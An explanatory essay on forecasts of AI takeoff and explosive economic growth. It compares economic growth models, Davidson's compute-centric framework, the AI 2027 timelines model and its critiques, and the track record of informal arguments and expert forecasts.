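In the faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Weak links delay the explosion, but income still becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

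These results depend on a measurement of which tasks machines have taken over since 1950. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

The simulations may also introduce automation too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes a later version, in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

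AI could still be dangerous if economic growth stayed slow. Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also bring its risks forward, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it had much effect on GDP.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu note that investment can buy more machines but not more people. They argue that if AI could replace workers, an economy could use its output to build more AI workers. Doubling both workers and machines would double output even with no new ideas. The extra workers would also make discoveries, which everyone can use at the same time, so output would more than double.

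Besiroglu uses the same theory to explain the past. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. In the twentieth century, growth stayed near 2% because human populations can grow by only a few per cent a year. Electricity and computers did not remove that limit, since they could not fully replace people.

In this argument, growth explodes if the returns to research, r, plus the returns to capital exceed one, so r itself can be below one. The returns to capital are the percentage gain in output from 1% more machines and AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu use economy-wide estimates that put r at only about 0.32, so the returns to capital would have to exceed 0.68. Economists usually assume they would be close to one, because a second identical factory should produce as much as the first.

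Erdil and Besiroglu also find that growth could explode without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that hardware matching the human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output in AI workers and other capital could grow by 30% a year. Many Western countries have saved 20% of their output. But if each AI worker cost ten times more, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The result therefore depends heavily on a rough estimate of how much computing the brain does.

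Growth could be explosive for a while even if AI never automated everything. Removing most of the weak links would bring a large one-off gain, and if that gain arrived quickly enough, annual growth would be very high until the gain ran out.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They took regulation more seriously, although they doubted that governments could restrict AI worldwide for long. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned that their models had not been tested under such conditions.

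### Where Clancy and Besiroglu disagree

In their 2023 debate, Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy assumed AI that could do most or all of what people do. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that this would lead to explosive growth, meaning at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy gave it a 10% to 20% chance. Because both estimates assume such AI, they could differ even if Besiroglu and Clancy agreed about how capable AI will become.

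Besiroglu argued that even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks, automating the rest could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred. The formula for the last tenth of research tasks, applied to this quarter, gives gains of that size when σ is between about 0.4 and 0.7, assuming unlimited AI labour and people free to concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, it gives at most a sevenfold gain.

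How quickly a gain arrives matters as much as its size. A tenfold gain adds about 26% a year if it arrives over ten years, 8% over thirty years and 2.3% over a century. A tenfold gain over three decades would therefore fall well short of explosive growth, although Besiroglu thought that automation within decades would be fast enough to produce it.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. For example, crops and drug trials take time, many professions require a licence, and audiences still pay to see live performers. Much of AI's work might also go into contests with no overall gain, such as rival companies' advertising campaigns. Industries without such obstacles might improve enormously, but their products would become so cheap that they would hardly count towards GDP.

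Besiroglu replied that people could avoid many of these delays. Engineers could launch dozens of different rocket designs at once instead of launching one, watching it explode and redesigning it. The remaining human tasks would also become more expensive, which would give investors a strong reason to automate them. Clancy pointed out that rising wages have always given investors that reason, yet growth has not accelerated.

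Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. This is the strongest reason to think the past could be a poor guide. But the argument assumes businesses will not need to reorganise much around AI, which Clancy doubted.

By the end, Besiroglu thought any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable. Clancy still expected AI to raise growth somewhat but did not trust economic models to predict anything so far outside experience.

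### When money joins the loop

The economy can also speed up AI. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys chips and data that improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens inside AI companies, which buy more chips as they grow even if national output barely changes. Investors can also provide the money before the revenue arrives.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the way discoveries in one field help research in others. Growth explodes if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

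Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation takes until about 2060 to reach the same point. Much of the gap arises because Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is already automated at the start, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that automation happens gradually.

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a sum of three parts:

software loop + training loop + research-chip loop > 1

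In the software loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the training loop, more capable AI earns money that buys training chips and data. In the research-chip loop, AI also earns money, but the money buys chips to run experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

To find the strength of a loop, multiply the elasticities along it. For the two loops that pass through algorithms, also divide by β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented:

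- 1% better algorithms, or 1% more training chips, make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more data makes it 0.1% more capable.
- 1% more capable AI raises income by 0.5% and makes algorithms improve 0.6% faster.
- 1% more research chips make algorithms improve 0.4% faster.
- Spending on chips and data rises in line with income, and β is 0.5.

| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 | 0.6 |
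| Training chips and data | 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Research chips | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All three together | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 1.1 |

Together the loops add up to 1.1, so progress accelerates. A software specialist who looked only at the first loop (0.6), or an economist who looked only at the loops that run through income (0.5), would wrongly expect progress to fade.

The result also depends on how much income AI generates. If 1% more capable AI raised income by only 0.25%, the two economic loops would be half as strong. The total would fall to 0.85, and progress would fade.

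Nobody can yet fill in this table with real numbers. Cunningham and colleagues say that adding the economic loops requires estimating five more elasticities. One of these is the effect of AI capabilities on output, for which they found little direct evidence. They also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. So a total above one would show that progress could accelerate, but if the acceleration depended on new chip factories, it might take years to become noticeable.

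### Faster research without faster growth

So far, capability has been a single quantity that helps equally with research and everything else. Cunningham and colleagues also consider splitting it into narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities.

AI could therefore become much better at AI research while improving slowly at nursing or running a building site. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term. AI gets quick feedback on algorithms and proofs, but not on most other work.

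Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strength of the feedback on algorithms is 1.1, so algorithmic progress accelerates, but that each 1% improvement in algorithms makes further improvements 0.2% less effective at raising broad capabilities. Subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 leaves 0.9, which is below one, so broad capabilities would keep improving but not accelerate.

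In that case, technologists could be right about AI research and economists right about GDP. The split would also weaken the economic loops, although AI companies can earn a lot from narrow skills such as programming.

The separation between narrow and broad progress might not last, because an AI that was only good at improving algorithms might discover a way to learn new jobs from very few examples. Its progress would then quickly become broad. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, but they also think such systems might keep raising benchmark scores without making such a breakthrough.

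### What economists and executives expect

Economists disagree widely even about the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl say economists are "far from a consensus" on how AI will affect growth.

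In a survey that Clancy and Besiroglu cited in 2023, 61% of economic experts were uncertain whether AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 20% thought it would. By July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates had joined other economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but people can support such a call without expecting explosive growth.

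By early 2026, nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, covered more than 5,000 executives. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, less than half a percentage point a year for each.

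These answers are evidence against the idea that output closely follows capability, since AI improved enormously over those three years. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly everything, because executives know their own businesses but have never seen such an AI. Growth figures may not resolve the question soon either, since in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates every task looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never does.

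## How much of a detailed model's answer is judgement?

Models of takeoff often give exact-looking answers, such as infinite income around 2060 or a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year. Both the inputs to the equations and the form of the equations are uncertain. The spread of a simulation's answers reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but usually not about the form, because every run uses the same equations. Tadepalli's 200,000 draws, for example, varied six inputs to a single model.

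### The doomsday equation

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation in *Science* that predicted doomsday on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the human population would become infinite.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster's team argued that people can communicate and work together, so a larger population may be better at overcoming nature's limits. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

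N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Whenever the time left until doomsday halves, the population roughly doubles. Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the last, as in Ord's four-year example.

With only three constants, the equation matched nearly two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of about 7%. But the data could not determine the day of doomsday, because the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The Friday comes from converting the decimals in 2026.87 into a date. *End of the world in 2026?*, an article with an interactive version of the equation, points out that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17.

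The equation then did well on data that von Foerster's team had never seen. Umpleby lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. It fell behind the curve around 2000. For the start of 2020, the equation gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual population.

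Population growth had been slowing since the 1960s. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, ties the equation to the same loop between population and technology that Besiroglu described. Technology kept improving after 1960 but no longer sped up population growth. The equation reaches infinity for any positive constants, so different constants would only have changed the date.

One warning sign was that the equation, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster's team treated this as a joke, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinite population either. The team also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and the team itself to within about 10. All of these margins assume that the curve has the right shape, so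 the fact that they shrink does not show that knowledge was growing.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents a much more detailed model. Takeoff in this model begins when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could automate all of them. The model therefore covers the approach to human-level AI more than what follows.

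Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train an AI that can do all the tasks than one that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the computing that a dollar buys and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. The speed is how fast effective compute grows. It rises as AI takes over more tasks, because AI speeds up research on algorithms and chips and makes the economy richer.

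Davidson's best guess for the distance was 10,000-fold, but he considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. He guessed that two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might be enough. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, so this suggests about 100,000-fold. He also used data linking a 10% larger brain to about five more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", as he put it, gave about 100-fold.

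Other inputs had a firmer basis, but not all of them.

| Input | Davidson's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, with 2020 algorithms | 10^36 operations | An earlier report that used the human brain as a guide |
| Distance from 20% of tasks to all of them | 10,000-fold | Comparisons between AI models and between brains |
| Doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of hardware research | 5 | Historical data |
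| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of software research | 1.25 | Historical data, with a "shaky" estimate of spending |
| Share of tasks AI can automate when investors "wake up" | 6% | Best guess |
| Yearly growth in hardware research spending after that | 17% | Eyeballing growth in comparable fields |
| Most that unlimited AI could speed up hardware research without more equipment | 100-fold | "Wild guess" |

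The inputs in the first two rows affected the length of takeoff most. When Davidson lowered the central estimate in the first row to about 10^31, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

Building the model in stages showed how much each part contributed.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, with human investment only | 8 years |
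| Full model, with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI helping, at best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2.9 years |

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical summary, gives a slightly different median of 3.6 years. The range matters more than either figure. In the 10,000 runs, the middle 80% of takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

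Davidson's own estimate is a wider range, between 0.3 and 20 years. He widened the model's range by eye because the equations assume that AI improves smoothly and leave out the time it takes to gather data and put new systems to work.

The model also gave a result that is hard to reach by intuition and does not depend on any one date. If the computing needed for full automation is fixed, a longer distance between 20% automation and full automation makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because AI that can do 20% of the tasks arrives earlier and starts helping with research.

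Several of the inputs soon became outdated. Computing and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model predicted human-level AI around 2040 with his original settings, but the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

### How the AI 2027 model worked

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The group developed a model alongside the story and used it mostly to check that the date was plausible.

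That model, in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". Such an AI could do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster, and the company could run 30 copies of it for each human engineer. The arrival of this AI would start the scenario's takeoff.

The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizons. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time, and assumed that this length doubled every 4.5 months. They disagreed about what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's was 10 years, mainly because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real ones.

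They also disagreed slightly about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. One reason was that doublings had recently become faster, although the evidence was only a few data points. The other was that someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one. With their central estimates, the choice of curve matters a great deal:

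| Time horizon needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Infinite | Never | 3.75 years |

These times leave out how much AI would speed up its own development. Lifland assumed that by the time a superhuman coder arrived, AI would be making algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic assumed 5.5 times. Because the speed-up grew gradually, even the option they called exponential was faster than exponential.

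Lifland preferred the second method. It starts from the date AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for seven gaps between the benchmark and real work. Some of these estimates drew on data, but others were guesses. Lifland allowed 1.7 months for learning a company's specialised work because it felt "a little harder than parallel projects", the previous gap on the list. He added 5.5 months for anything he had failed to think of, while professional forecasters from FutureSearch added 14.7.

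The median date from this method was 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The equations were the same each time, so the five-year difference came entirely from people's judgement about the inputs.

### titotal's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objecting most strongly to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

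A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The simulation's most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change would delay reaching Lifland's 10-year target by more than 13 years with steady doublings, but by only about eight months on the superexponential curve. On that curve, the date therefore hardly depends on how capable AI is today, which is one of the few inputs anyone has measured.

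The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself guessed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The curves from the central estimates did not match METR's historical data well either. The AI 2027 team had publicly shared a graph that matched better, but it did not come from the model.

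titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points to show how little past data narrows down forecasts. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving reasons to ignore some of the data. Their forecasts for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

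The second method had a different problem. Its simulation used dates that the forecasters chose themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland and Jurkovic had also fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which reached their target score of 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation didn't use it. The curve also depended on a guess, because they had assumed that scores would level off at around 2. If they had assumed 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target.

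### Replies and revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the public graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and said that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility.

They argued that forecasters have to estimate some of the most important factors by judgement because nobody has data on them. This is a reasonable defence of guessing, since leaving out AI's effect on research amounts to guessing that it is zero. But it does not justify any particular guess, such as 10%.

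Lifland also responded to the 15-nanosecond test, saying that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the argument that longer tasks need few new skills is weaker for short tasks. On this view, the curve is an approximation that works only near today's time horizons. But users of the original model had to know this and lower that chance themselves.

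By then Lifland had already revised the model in response to other feedback. The new version moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 for the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the second. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. A note added to the write-up in December 2025 describes a bug in the original code. In one example, AI should have been making progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the program used 3.06. The bug had made the median about nine months too early, and varying the inputs would not have revealed it.

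AI Futures Project also released a new three-stage model that month. In it, AI first automates coding, then learns to choose research directions as well as the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without humans. With this model, the group forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than it had with its previous one. It said changes to the modelling, mainly of how AI speeds up research, had moved its views more than new evidence had. The choice of equations therefore mattered about as much as the choice between Jurkovic's inputs and FutureSearch's.

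The dates then moved closer again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone was now defined as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in time horizons, because it was unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the second can be worked out by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that automated coding would need 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little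 over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

The full model gives similar results, so most of its detail has little effect on this date. The detail matters more for what happens afterwards. For instance, the August version was the first to include the time needed to retrain AI on improved algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Kokotajlo found it somewhat reassuring that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without realising it.

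### AI 2027 against events

The August update also compared AI 2027 with what had happened, and estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027.

They thought the scenario had been very accurate about the automation of coding in early 2026 and about China's best models being roughly six months behind. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. A survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had not risen as predicted, and AI was speeding up research less than in the scenario. They were assessing their own predictions, and the result depended on which measures they included.

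The model's forecasts are harder to grade because most of their dates are still ahead. Lifland's original time-horizon method gave 2026 as the most likely year. That year is almost over, and AI companies still employ human engineers. But the original 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039, so it also included the later dates he came to prefer.

METR's doubling time of 131 days, about 4.3 months, is close to the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, which is an important input to their model. This supports their starting speed but not their claim that doublings would keep getting shorter. The doomsday equation's population forecasts also stayed close to the actual figures for decades before they failed.

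### False precision and open guesses

titotal's broader complaint was that code and graphs made guesses look like research. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on it. Most of them probably never learned that a superhuman coder's date could depend on an unexplained 10%, or that the lead author's own median had already moved to 2028 before publication.

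Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that publishing a flawed model lets other people criticise it and build on it. The critique is good evidence for this. Because the code was public, a Reddit user could change one number and expose a strange feature of the curve, which would have been impossible if the forecast had only been a statement that 2027 felt about right.

But publishing a model helps only if somebody checks it. Dozens of people reviewed drafts of the AI 2027 story, yet almost none of them examined the timelines model closely, and nobody raised titotal's objections before publication. The corrections improved later versions, but by then the original date had already spread. A published model is therefore a better guide to what its authors disagree about, and why, than to the date it predicts.

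Modellers can account for some of the uncertainty about which equation to use by giving weight to several forms, as Lifland and Jurkovic did with their three kinds of growth. This works only for forms that someone has thought of and taken seriously. Von Foerster's team knew about curves that level off, but did not think they suited a species that can cooperate.

Forecasters have to allow for everything else by judgement. In April 2025 Lifland's preferred method gave December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. He has since said that 2030 looks closer to the truth, which would mean that his adjustment made the forecast more accurate.

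## How have informal arguments and expert forecasts fared?

People argued informally about takeoff long before anyone built models as detailed as Lifland's, and some of their claims are now old enough to check.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Much of the dispute was about what kind of evidence could answer the question.

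Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve one another, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he counted at most three occasions in history when a burst of such improvement had a large and lasting effect on world growth.

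The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools for its own work. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never made his team radically more productive. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

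Hanson took general ideas that economists had tested on familiar cases, such as how innovations spread among competitors, and applied them to AI. Yudkowsky thought these ideas would fail because human brains had done the thinking in every case and had stayed much the same. Engelbart's tools, for instance, did not make his team any cleverer.

Yudkowsky's test for UberTool was no more exact. He would take the plan seriously if its innovation was on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he called this his "intuitive answer". Both men argued about the strength of a feedback loop without putting a number on it.

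Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on speed than their debate suggests. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson predicted that, with machine intelligence, the world economy would double every one to twelve months. Hanson mainly doubted that one small team could get far ahead of everyone else.

### Return curves and the Lucas critique

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to make the argument more precise. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked for growth curves showing how much ability an AI gains from each further investment in improving it. Each side could then say which curves it thought history had already ruled out.

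He described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", a single AI improves itself quickly without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky also warned against extending past trends, drawing on the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a pattern in past data may break when a new policy changes how people behave. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. But when governments tried to create jobs by letting prices rise, workers and firms came to expect the inflation, and the jobs did not last. Trends in computing may break in a similar way, because they come from a period when people did the research at human speed.

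Fermi's reactor shows how badly a trend can mislead. Its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control, only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If Fermi had raised the multiplication factor by roughly another 0.6%, the reaction would no longer have depended on those late neutrons and, by Yudkowsky's figures, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Nobody could have predicted this from a graph of the reactor's past output, but Fermi could because he understood how uranium atoms behave.

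Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands AI research that well. The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust extrapolation, but it does not show whether actual results will be above or below the trend.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the case for gradual takeoff passed from Hanson to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one that is already changing the world.

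Yudkowsky pointed to the apparent leap from apes to humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could suddenly increase that ability a lot. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they are less likely to overlook such an easy gain.

Christiano also proposed a test, quoted by AI Impacts, in which takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. The test depends on the order of these doublings, not on whether takeoff lasts for years. Even the slower doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

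### What has happened since

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. But he seems to have been right that progress would need many small insights from many people. Today's leading models combine ideas and data from a very large community, and no company has yet gained a large lead over all its rivals.

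In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI first improves itself and then becomes able to predict protein structures. In 2020 Google DeepMind largely solved that problem with AlphaFold, a specialised, human-designed program that could not redesign itself. This fits Christiano's expectation that weaker systems would have important effects first.

The fizzle scenario has fared badly, since AI now does a great deal of skilled programming and mathematics. But its premise was partly right, because steady gains in AI have often taken exponentially more computing. Companies have been willing to pay for it.

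Christiano's economic test has not been settled. World output is growing by only a few per cent a year, so a complete four-year doubling is probably at least several years away. If the first one-year doubling came in 2031, takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled over a four-year period that ended before 2031.

Christiano now thinks there may be much less time. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If such an AI soon doubled world output in a year, takeoff would be fast by his definition.

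None of this settles the main dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which was about what happens once AI can improve itself with little human help.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled before a takeoff. In November 2021 they found that they disagreed about whether an AI would perform well enough by 2025 to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

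Christiano at first gave less than 4%. He raised this to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and AI developers would have four contests in which to get lucky. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and gave at least 16%.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results, and Christiano agreed that this settled the matter. Both forecasters had thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Someone who had trusted them equally should therefore give Yudkowsky's views up to twice as much weight as Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's views would have deserved only about 10% more weight than Yudkowsky's, because the two had given that outcome similar probabilities, 92% and 84%.

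Christiano moved his estimate in the right direction when he looked up the thresholds, but not nearly far enough. He could learn from them how many problems an AI had to solve, but not how quickly training methods would improve. A play-money prediction market on the same question was at 58% at one point, higher than either man's estimate.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. An AI winning gold would suggest to him that progress depended more on engineering effort than on the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning.

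A Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold in 2024, which weakens that inference because the 2025 result was not a sudden jump. Both men underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but their error does not show whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to a larger group in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some participants were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

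| Forecaster | Probability of Olympiad gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% |

In 2025 the institute reviewed the tournament's accuracy and found similar errors on three other tests of AI. Superforecasters had given probabilities of roughly 7% to 20% to the scores that AI reached. Experts were closer on every test, at 21% to 44%, but their probabilities were still too low.

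The review also found little relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term existential risk, so short-term accuracy may be a poor guide to whose long-term views to trust.

*2025 in AI predictions* checked predictions about 2025 made since 2023 and found that most, by contrast, had overestimated AI. These were notable predictions that people chose to make, which they are more likely to do if they expect impressive results soon. Tournament results are less affected by this problem because organisers ask everyone the same questions.

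Warnings about AI risk have also been wrong about timing. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert remembers loud debates in 2023 and 2024 about dangers that did not arrive when predicted. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) thinks the culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern. That may explain why some people there expect a takeoff soon, but they could still be right.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that regularly surveys the same several hundred experts about AI, so it can track how their forecasts change as AI improves. Many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040, though, so nobody can score those answers yet.

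### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel has made one of the most prominent recent arguments for a fast takeoff. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel (2026) changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he recalls that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. It reached Olympiad gold in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel attributes such successes to AI's great persistence and its ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

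Patel expects these strengths to matter even more in AI research, because AI companies mostly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians mostly want to understand, and solving many problems gives them only part of that. His example is the Transformer, which appeared in 2017. Researchers had already found that attention, its central mechanism, was useful, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that tried every promising combination of known ideas might find many such inventions.

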